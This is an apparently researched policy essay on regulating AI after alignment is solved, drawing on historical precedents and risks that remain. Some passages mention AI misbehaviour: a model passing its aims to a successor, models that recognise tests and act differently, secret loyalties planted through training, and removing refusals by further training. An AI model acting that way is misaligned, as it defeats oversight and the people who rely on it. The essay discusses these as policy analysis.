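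Under the safety-case approach, several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much existential risk each company would create over a coming period. The government would average the estimates for each company and require the result to stay below a limit. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed preparing safety cases before training as well as before release. A safety case prepared before training can't include tests of the finished model, so it has to rely on the training method, that method's record with earlier models, and plans for what to do if the new model turns out more capable than expected. A well-understood alignment method would therefore be even more useful before training than before release.

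In the AI Futures Project example that Gan's model draws on, three companies racing through an 18-month takeoff run a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A safety-case regime might reduce the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. That works out at roughly 1% a month for each company:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

The numbers are illustrative, and the AI Futures Project calls the limit enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The same monthly limit would also allow a total risk of about 60% if the slower takeoff lasted 30 months instead of 18. A regulator who wants to control the total risk has to tighten the monthly limit as the dangerous period gets longer.

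The AI Futures Project prefers safety cases if governments can run them well, partly because a constant limit on computing power causes most of its delay while systems are still fairly weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help with the safety work. Safety cases also give companies a reason to do more than slow down, because lowering their assessed risk would give them more freedom, which it would not do under a fixed limit. For example, a company that caught a model trying to pass its aims to its successor could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model, monitoring its agents more closely or switching to a design whose reasoning people can read.

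Fixed limits are easier to enforce fairly. An auditor can count how many processors a company uses for research, but an estimate of takeover risk is a judgment that companies will try to influence. If three equally weighted assessors estimated monthly risks of 0.2%, 0.4% and 3%, the average would be 1.2%, and a company with a 1% limit would have a strong incentive to get the third assessor replaced. A hostile government could also use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project adds that monthly assessments may do little to encourage long-term alignment research, and that a bad safety-case regime could displace rules that are harder to manipulate.

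The choice between them affects how much of a safety improvement turns into extra speed. In a hypothetical example, one company's monthly risk rises with the square of its speed. A 1% monthly limit keeps the company to a speed at which the dangerous period lasts 24 months, for a total risk of about 21%. A new alignment method then halves the risk at any given speed.

| Rule | Length of the dangerous period | Total risk |
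|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 24 months | 21% |
| Fixed limit on research, after it | 24 months | 11% |
| 1% monthly risk limit, after it | 17 months | 16% |

Under a fixed limit on research, the company can't speed up, so it keeps the full reduction in risk. Under the risk limit, it can go about 41% faster, which cancels a little under half of that reduction. Regulators could prevent this by lowering the risk limit when a better method arrived, but they would have to resist companies that had expected to profit from the method by moving faster.

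A full solution would reverse the comparison. If the new method removed almost all of the danger, the risk limit would no longer slow the company's development. The fixed limit would still slow it for the full 24 months with almost no benefit to safety, and the company would still devote a quarter of its computing power to research on a largely solved problem.

Fixed limits are also safer if a supposed solution doesn't work. If assessors wrongly believe that a method works, a safety-case regime lets companies speed up even though the danger is unchanged. A fixed limit on computing power stays in place because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the method. Regulators could keep a fixed limit until a method had worked on several generations of models, then switch to safety cases. The AI Futures Project recommends a similar order for a different reason: it would start with the simplest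 rules because good assessors take time to find and prepare.

Competition with China could also lead the United States to relax its limits, even without progress on safety. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American developers stopped, Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up. It suggests relaxing the American risk limit if China accelerates and tightening it if China adopts similar rules. An alignment solution that only American companies used would not remove this pressure. If both countries adopted the solution, slowing down would be less risky for the United States, though it would also have less reason to do so.

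### Agreements between companies

In a private agreement, companies could try to include exit conditions such as the checkpoints Amodei suggested in September. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would need specified alignment certifications before its developer went further. American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output.

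An agreement's legality depends largely on which test a court applies. If its sole purpose is to restrict output, it is illegal *per se*, which means the court doesn't weigh its benefits. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save such an agreement. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and compares the benefits with the harm to competition. In a 1978 case that the firm cites, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument.

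An alignment solution could make cooperation easier to defend. Holland & Knight distinguishes a joint promise to slow down from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. If an alignment method already existed, companies could agree to use it and each remain free to develop as fast as it allowed. That looks more like a common safety standard than a limit on output. But if only the largest companies could afford to meet the standard, a smaller rival might still complain that it had been shut out.

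Existing exemptions for joint research only partly protect companies from antitrust law, so Amodei has said that coordination may require government mediation or antitrust waivers. A government can give a waiver an expiry date or make it depend on continued evidence of danger. Either condition would be useful, because companies used to limiting competition might be reluctant to admit that the safety reason had gone. OpenAI's plan for standards agreed between laboratories is more exposed to antitrust challenges than Amodei's plan for a law, since companies that obey a statute have not conspired to restrict competition.

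### Who would lift a restriction, and how quickly

A restriction can end as soon as an official accepts the evidence if it has a built-in exit condition; otherwise, the law has to be changed. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains how hard it is to pass an AI law in the first place. A bill normally needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats will have 56 in the new Congress. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives.

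The same rules would apply to repeal. If Congress passed a permanent ban in 2027 and researchers solved alignment in 2029, 41 senators could keep the ban in place, and so could a president with the support of a third of either chamber. They might have good reasons unrelated to alignment, or they might distrust the new method. A company that expected such a delay would have less reason to invest in alignment to win permission to proceed.

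An agency could make the decision faster than a legislature. The European Commission, for example, can change the computing threshold for systemic-risk models without a new Act. An agency could approve a proven method within months and withdraw its approval if the method failed on a later model. It could also approve a bad method just as quickly, under pressure from companies that pay higher salaries and know more about their own systems. Amodei's proposal for a qualified agency therefore depends on technical staff who can tell whether a method works, even when the case for it is persuasive.

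State laws would complicate any federal decision to relax the rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Under that arrangement, a developer could convince federal regulators that its model was aligned and still be unable to release it in a state with a stricter law.

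## What regulators did when other technologies became safer

No government has had to decide how to regulate AI after alignment is solved, but governments have faced similar decisions about other technologies, and their responses varied. American officials relaxed the rules on gene splicing within a few years. Governments tightened their ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer once substitutes were close to ready. Congress ordered cleaner cars before anyone knew how to build them. California has let driverless cars spread but has withdrawn permission after failures.

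### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen worked out how to make it in the early 1970s, and researchers usually copied it inside the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some feared that a bacterium carrying the wrong gene might escape and spread cancer, as The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* recounts. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to put off the most worrying experiments, and they did so even though no law required it.

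In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They could not say how large the danger was, but *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. The four levels of protection ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The statement recommended postponing a few experiments, including the cloning of toxin genes.

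The main technical remedy was a weakened host, a bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Participants at Asilomar realised that they could build such bacteria, and thought these might make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Berg and colleagues allowed researchers to start work in moderate-risk laboratories on purified DNA from viruses that do not cause cancer, then move to low-risk laboratories when safer hosts became available. Researchers had to test the weakened bacteria rigorously before relying on them, and participants agreed to share improved versions freely.

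The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. For some of the riskier work, researchers had to use a host in which no more than one cell in 100 million would preserve the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama built a strain that met this standard, and NIH approved it that December. The strain carried a kind of alignment tax, because it was so delicate that many researchers disliked using it.

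NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from January 1979, and by 1982 it had exempted most experiments with K-12, the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. It did so mainly because biologists had learned that K-12 was less dangerous than they had feared. If the weakened bacteria had been the main reason, NIH would have relaxed the rules only for laboratories that used them. Curtiss told NIH in 1977 that his own tests had persuaded him K-12 was safer than feared. Infectious disease specialists concluded the same year that researchers could not plausibly turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident. Biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium would rarely make a working protein from a random piece of animal DNA. In a later NIH experiment, bacteria carrying a single copy of a mouse virus's DNA failed to infect mice.

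Barriers and weakened hosts let researchers restart work before they knew how large the danger was. Regulators later lifted most of the restrictions because new evidence showed that the danger was small. In Carlsmith's terms, safety progress was the main reason work restarted, and risk evaluation was the main reason the restrictions were later relaxed. Nobody knows whether the weakened hosts ever prevented an accident, because there might not have been one without them.

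Use of recombinant DNA grew quickly. American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria in October 1982, and the technology became a routine tool in biology. The NIH modeled its guidelines on Asilomar's, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the meeting's broader lessons remain controversial.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, foams and electronics. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The remedy was to replace CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont, the largest producer, first resisted this and later campaigned for it.

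DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, but argued that regulators should wait for that research. American companies and agencies largely ended the use of CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s anyway, while European producers kept selling them for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market as a result. Because the restrictions applied only in the United States, they mostly helped foreign competitors.

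DuPont already had partial substitutes by then. It had spent about $70 million looking for them in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). But some candidates were toxic and others were expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were cheap and legal. DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. An alignment method that makes AI systems much more expensive or less capable might go unused in the same way.

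In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986, DuPont changed its position and supported a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. It said it could introduce alternatives in volume within roughly five years if the incentives were right, but still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger.

DuPont's managers said they had followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe think that profit also mattered, along with the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs had become a poor business. The company expected substitutes, which only a few large firms could make, to sell for five to ten times as much, so it needed governments to create the market. Customers could bear the price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten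 times the price would add only $18, or 3%.

In September 1987, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which froze production of the main CFCs and then cut consumption by 20% and a further 30% by mid-1999 (Los Angeles Times, *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*). In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within two weeks, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, although its officials said alternatives for key uses were at least five years away (Los Angeles Times, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

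Falkner argues that this decision did as much as the new science to make a complete ban politically possible. The panel's report had not recommended any particular policy, and DuPont could have defended the 1987 compromise, as most of its customers did. According to Smith (1998), the company instead lobbied for deeper cuts than governments had planned. Before Montreal, though, it had wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten.

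Governments tightened the treaty as substitutes improved. In London in 1990, they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline to 1996. Some of the fastest progress came from customers who did not wait for DuPont. Electronics companies had insisted they needed one CFC to clean circuit boards, then found they could use other cleaners or skip the cleaning. World consumption of that CFC fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

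Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), among the first substitutes for CFCs, still damage the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs do. DuPont had invested heavily in HCFCs and fought to keep them legal. In Copenhagen, American negotiators won permission to use them in large air conditioners until 2030. Meanwhile, Greenpeace had persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. By 1996, that technology had 90% of the German household market but had not caught on in North America. A company that helped pass an alignment rule and sells the accepted method might similarly resist a better one.

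Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because of unusual weather. Scientists quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) still expect recovery by the 2070s, and estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026).

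### Car exhaust

In the 1960s, California required pollution controls on cars only after enough developers had produced working devices, which gave carmakers little reason to produce them. In 1969, the Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to keep clean technology off the market, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, and they settled by agreeing not to exchange unpublished policies on pollution devices. An AI law that took effect only once somebody had solved alignment might give companies a similar reason to delay.

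In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress set emissions limits knowing that the technology to meet them did not yet exist, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*. Carmakers had to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. Lee Iacocca of Ford called the bill "a threat to the entire American economy", as quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*.

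The remedy was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe whose metal coating turns harmful gases into less harmful ones. Manufacturers introduced converters that treated hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1975, and ones that also treated nitrogen oxides in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Lead ruins the coating, so the government also had to require unleaded petrol for the new cars, beginning in 1974 (*Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*). The carmakers were wrong that the law would stop production, but their objection to the deadlines had some merit. Regulators and Congress postponed the deadlines several times, and in 1977 Congress loosened the target for nitrogen oxides.

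The Act specified how clean a car had to be and left the method open. Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no catalyst. Catalytic converters became standard because they were the most practical way for most companies to comply. Lawmakers can also make a law of this kind stricter as technology improves, without guessing which method will work best.

Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to an environmental law professor in Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. Americans also drive roughly three times as far in total. If each mile produces 1% as much pollution as it did in 1970, total pollution from driving is about 3% of its 1970 level, so the extra driving has cancelled only about 2% of the improvement. Most of the extra driving would have happened anyway, as the population and incomes grew.

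This offset is much smaller than those researchers found for safer race cars, probably because drivers barely notice their own exhaust. Most of the harm falls on other people, so hardly anyone had been driving less to avoid it. For the same reason, few buyers would have paid extra for a converter if the law had not required one. Similarly, an AI developer that ignored the harm it might do to others would not speed up because of an alignment method, but it would not pay much for one either.

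Inspectors could measure exhaust in grams per mile, which made the law enforceable. Even so, in 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official tests and turn their pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. AI models that recognise tests pose the same problem, but inspectors can measure a car's exhaust on any road, and nobody has an equivalent way to measure a model's aims.

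### Driverless cars

Driverless cars can cause ordinary crashes, and the remedy is better driving software. California approves the cars in steps. A company tests them with a human driver on board, then without one, and eventually carries paying passengers. In August 2023, state regulators let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The companies had to certify that they had tested their cars and considered them safe, but they did not have to prove that the cars were safer than human drivers.

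Two months later, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide and later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

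Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. By November 2026, it operated in 15 American cities (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*). September was its busiest month in California, with about 1.53 million driverless rides (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo's latest published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower, but that percentage is based on a small number of crashes. In the previous edition, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes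 than human drivers would have had, or 94% fewer, which implies about three crashes instead of about 50.

These are the company's own calculations. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. A regulator could easily fix this by requiring every company to report mileage.

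Hubbard notes that almost half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If the same were true in all five cities, Waymo would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger on board. That is still 64% below the human rate, and a fair comparison would probably favor Waymo more, because human taxi drivers also travel empty part of the time. The number of crashes can rise while the rate falls. In Los Angeles County, crashes involving Waymo cars tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although most were minor. The increase makes the roads more dangerous only if the new trips add to human driving instead of replacing it.

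California placed a new restriction on Waymo despite its good average safety record. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 17 November 2026, the DMV ordered it off the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard" (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)). Three of its cars had driven into an active construction zone, and another had tried to get around a police roadblock, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo told federal regulators of 11 closed-lane incidents since the start of October, none of which had caused a collision or an injury. It recalled the software on all 4,488 of its cars and stopped freeway trips everywhere until it could solve the problem.

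The DMV therefore acted before anyone was hurt, but let Waymo keep driving on city streets, where its record was much longer. Millions of safe miles in the city had been little help in predicting how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane. An AI system's record is similarly little help in predicting what the system will do with new powers. The recall covered the whole fleet because every car could make the same mistake. Copies of a misaligned model could also all make the same mistake.

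### What made the difference

The table compares the four remedies by the features that seem most likely to explain how regulators responded.

| Case | Could outsiders verify the remedy? | Cost | Owner | Who had to follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, with laboratory and animal tests | Slower, more awkward experiments | Nobody, since researchers shared the strains | Researchers with NIH money |
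| Ozone | Yes, by tracking production and measuring the air | High per kilogram, low per finished product | A few large chemical companies at first | Eventually every country |
| Car exhaust | Yes, apart from cars built to cheat the test | An extra part in each car, plus unleaded petrol | Several carmakers and suppliers | Everyone selling new cars in the United States |
| Driverless cars | Partly, from company data | Billions of dollars in development | Each company has its own | Companies operating in a given state |

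Regulators could verify the remedy best in the first three cases, but they lifted most of their restrictions only for recombinant DNA. For CFCs and car exhaust, a working remedy made refrigeration and driving safe to continue, and governments legally required everyone to adopt the remedy. A cheap and proven alignment method could similarly lead to wider use of AI and a permanent legal duty to use the method.

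Recombinant DNA resembles AI in that the experts who built the technology raised the alarm before any disaster. But most of those experts were academics, and NIH could withhold their grants. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) cites Asilomar as a success but argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back, though scientific rivals may. An AI system might also behave differently when tested, which weakened bacteria cannot do. NIH's quick relaxation of its rules is therefore a poor guide to how quickly regulators could safely relax rules on AI.

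The ozone treaty is the better precedent for competition between countries. Almost any producer would have lost business by stopping alone, so DuPont wanted a rule that also bound its foreign rivals. The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. DuPont's case is relevant to David Sacks's charge that AI companies ask for regulation to capture the regulators, because DuPont expected to profit from the rule it supported and the rule still protected the ozone layer. However, CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on advanced AI for almost all of theirs, so they would lose far more by stopping unless alignment let them keep selling much the same product.

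Car exhaust is the clearest case for setting a standard before the solution exists. Congress could take that risk because a missed deadline meant a few more years of dirty air, which could still be cleaned up later. If companies missed a deadline for aligning superintelligent AI and lawmakers postponed it, as Congress did for cars, the result might be disastrous. An AI standard would have to stop deployment when companies missed it, and lawmakers would have to resist pressure to extend the deadline.

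Driverless cars are the closest technical comparison because they are AI systems, and they show that a regulator can approve AI one use at a time. But they are the weakest guide to catastrophic risk, because California could let companies learn on public roads from crashes that were too small to be catastrophic.

Four cases chosen for their differences can't show how often regulators respond in each way. They also overrepresent successes, because historians and lawyers write most about remedies that worked. Low-tar cigarettes are an example of a remedy that failed. From 1967, American regulators had machines smoke cigarettes to measure their tar, and the new brands scored well. But real smokers took deeper puffs and covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, so they inhaled much more than the machines did, and many switched to these brands instead of quitting. The Federal Trade Commission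 did not withdraw its support for the test until 2008.

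## Reasons to restrict AI that alignment would not remove

Governments would still have several reasons to restrict AI after alignment was solved. Some developers might not adopt the alignment method. Even if every AI system did exactly what its developer intended, people could use AI to attack each other, and a small group might use obedient AI systems to take over a country. Most people could also lose their jobs or their political influence without anyone planning it.

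### Misuse

An AI system that is aligned with its users is more useful to a poisoner than a misaligned one, because he doesn't have to worry that it will get the recipe wrong or pursue some aim of its own.

A model aligned with its developer can refuse to help a malicious user, but its refusals have to be extremely reliable. Suppose 500 million people use a model and one in a million of them, or 500 people, wants to cause mass deaths. If the model wrongly helps with 1% of dangerous requests and each of the 500 asks once, about five get help. If each asks in a hundred different ways, and every attempt has the same independent chance of succeeding, more than 300 get help.

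Refusals also work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can train it further until it stops refusing. A developer therefore loses most of its control over misuse if it publishes the weights or someone steals them.

The other reply is that aligned AI will help defenders more than attackers. A commenter on Barten's *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) makes an ambitious case for this. The commenter argues that advanced industry could completely block bioweapons with physical barriers, detection and sterilisation, and that a rich society could find and fix almost any software flaw a poor attacker could find.

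This argument is more convincing for software than for biology, at least in the early years. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but installing air filters in millions of buildings could take a decade. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, defenders had nine weeks to use it before the company sold a similar model to everyone. Misuse is therefore a good reason to delay some releases until defenders are ready, even if the model is perfectly aligned.

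### Developers who skip the method

Otto Barten, who works on reducing existential risk, argues that aligning one powerful system is not enough, because people are safe only if nobody ever builds an unaligned one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned superintelligence would do something drastic to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. His toy example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run most advanced AI. Barten sees no sign that the leading laboratories plan such an act. Without one, he argues, regulators have to keep unsafe developers away from advanced AI even after researchers solve alignment.

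Barten argues that if regulators can stop almost everyone from building such systems, they can also stop the leading laboratories, which would prevent an AI takeover even if researchers never solved alignment. He thinks aligned AI could still cure diseases and make people richer, but he would leave alignment research to the companies and require them to prove that their systems are safe. He thinks people who care mainly about survival should work on regulation.

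The strength of this argument depends on the alignment tax and on how widely developers share the method. If 20 developers could each build a dangerous system, and the method were expensive or partly secret, each might have a 10% chance of skipping it. The chance that at least one would skip it would then be about 88%. If the method were public and almost free, each might have only a 1% chance of skipping it, and the chance that at least one would do so would fall to about 18%. Regulators would then have far less to do. But if computing became cheap enough for 200 developers to build such systems, that chance would rise to about 87%, even with the cheap method.

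One unaligned system might not cause a catastrophe if aligned systems can contain it. Barten calls this a third way to stay safe, alongside regulation and a pivotal act, but he thinks it would probably fail. The reader who expects AI to favour defenders disagrees, arguing that once aligned AI could run research, industry and security forces, it would keep expanding and eventually use resources in space. A later unaligned system could then never catch up in resources, even with equally good technology. This reader therefore sees almost no need for a lasting ban unless alignment fails.

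Barten replies that aligned systems would have to respect people's wishes, and that an alien industrial base in space would frighten most people whatever the companies told them. He also doubts that the first AI capable of taking over the world could build such a base. His doubts are strongest for the first years after a solution, when one careless developer could act before defences existed.

Another reader was more worried about the regulators, arguing that permanently preventing unauthorised AI would take a state more stable than any in history, with surveillance powers that its leaders could use against dissidents. Barten answered that governments need nearly the same rules with or without aligned AI, and that regulation often stops industries and researchers from doing things they want to do. Barten's answer seems right while advanced AI requires huge data centres, which inspectors can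 find. It would be much less reassuring if people could build a dangerous system on ordinary computers.

### How long a leader could wait

A company that had solved alignment might stop advancing its models' capabilities until others adopted the method, but only while its lead lasted. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, judging by public release dates. A writer at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, would add two months because American companies often use their best models internally long before releasing them.

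According to the Institute for Progress, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies close half of this gap through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's output.

The leading American company could probably wait between seven months and a little over a year before a Chinese company matched its current system. It could wait longer if it kept the system private, because Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back every model for an extra six months. If copying saves Chinese companies about six months, that delay might hardly change the balance.

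These figures also give a rough estimate of the alignment tax in lost time. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by about three and a quarter months. If only the leader used an alignment method, and the method needed 2% more computing power, the leader would lose about three days. Doubling the computing power needed would shorten the lead by more than three months, and quadrupling it would use up the whole lead that remains after distillation. Chinese companies, which are already behind, would lose the same amount of time if only they adopted a method that needed much more computing power.

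A leading AI company has good reason to give away its alignment method, since each company that adopts it becomes less dangerous. But a method that also makes models more useful, as human feedback did, would help competitors catch up. Distillation may be a poor substitute for sharing the method, because a company could copy much of an aligned model's skill without the training that made it aligned. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

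The lead could also shrink much faster than these estimates imply. Rodriguez describes a company whose AI systems do all of its research and make several months of progress during a competitor's one-month pause. At three times the usual speed, a company nine months behind would catch up with a paused leader in three months.

Seven months might be enough for Congress or a regulator to make every American company use the method, if they acted quickly, but it is very little time for a treaty. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol about two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, and they had been discussing the chemicals that caused it for years before that.

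### A small group with obedient machines

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how advanced AI could help a few people seize power. Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, plotters would not need anyone else's consent.

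Davidson and his co-authors identify three main dangers. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty that persists after other people start using it. A few people could have sole access to the best AI and use it to design weapons, plan and hack better than anyone else can.

An alignment solution could make the first danger worse. Today a would-be dictator has to worry that an army of AI systems might pursue its own aims, and a method that guaranteed obedience would remove that worry.

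Developers could use an alignment method to make AI systems refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI to follow the law and reject such orders, and a well-aligned system would follow those rules more reliably. But someone still has to decide who writes the rules. If two politicians both claim to have won an election, a military system that obeys the lawful president has to be told which one that is. Methods for checking a model's aims might also expose a secret loyalty to the people planning a coup, but only if someone outside that group can use them.

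This danger does not justify every kind of restriction. Independent audits, published rules for how models behave, and access for several branches of government would make a takeover harder. But a licensing system that left one company with the only advanced AI would make a takeover easier. Carlsmith has a similar worry about some forms of restraint.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to seize control. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies have less reason to serve them.

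A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages needs healthy, educated workers, so it has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals even when its leaders are selfish. If AI companies later provide 95% of its revenue, it has less reason to pay for those and more reason to build power stations for the companies. The companies can also use their wealth to lobby for friendlier laws. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people's losses of influence in the economy, culture and government would reinforce each other in this way until people could no longer reverse them.

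One reply is that aligned systems would warn their users and help them resist. People would still have votes and could own shares in AI companies. Pensioners have plenty of influence in most democracies even though they do no paid work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push people aside even if each company's AI were perfectly aligned with its owner. A company whose directors review every decision for a week will lose business to one that lets its AI decide in seconds, so no company can safely slow down alone, even if its owner regrets the result. Pensioners, who are supported without working, may also be a less reassuring example than they first seem, because their countries still depend on working people, many of them the pensioners' own relatives.

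The danger that people will lose influence once the economy can run without them is the most speculative of the dangers, because no country has ever had such an economy. It is also the hardest to address with a law that expires when a condition is met, because nobody could show before a model's release that people would still have influence 30 years later. Lasting rules about which decisions people must make, and who owns the wealth AI creates, would address the problem more directly than a pause.

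### Jobs

Alignment could make job losses happen sooner. An AI agent that needs constant supervision still leaves work for a supervisor, but a reliable one may replace both worker and supervisor. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch said he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Safer driving software would make that more likely.

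Economists usually reply that governments should let the technology spread and use some of the extra wealth to support people who lose their jobs. Banning it would protect some wages but keep many goods and services more expensive than necessary. This reply depends on governments sharing the wealth, which they may be less inclined to do if Kulveit and colleagues are right. Retraining a few thousand drivers a year is manageable, but retraining all of them at once probably isn't, so job loss is a better argument for gradual adoption than for a ban.

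People can worry about jobs and still like using AI at work. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September 2026, more American workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than expected it to make them harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Attitudes can also get worse with experience. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults became particularly sceptical, including about its effect on jobs.

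### How much public pressure rests on misalignment

Misalignment is probably not most Americans' main reason for wanting limits on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll of adults released on 30 September 2026, found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. It also found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Even if all of the 33% supported these standards and an alignment solution changed all their minds, 53% of adults would still support them.

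CBS News found the same order of concerns among 2,051 adults whom YouGov interviewed on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI would harm people on its own, and a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.

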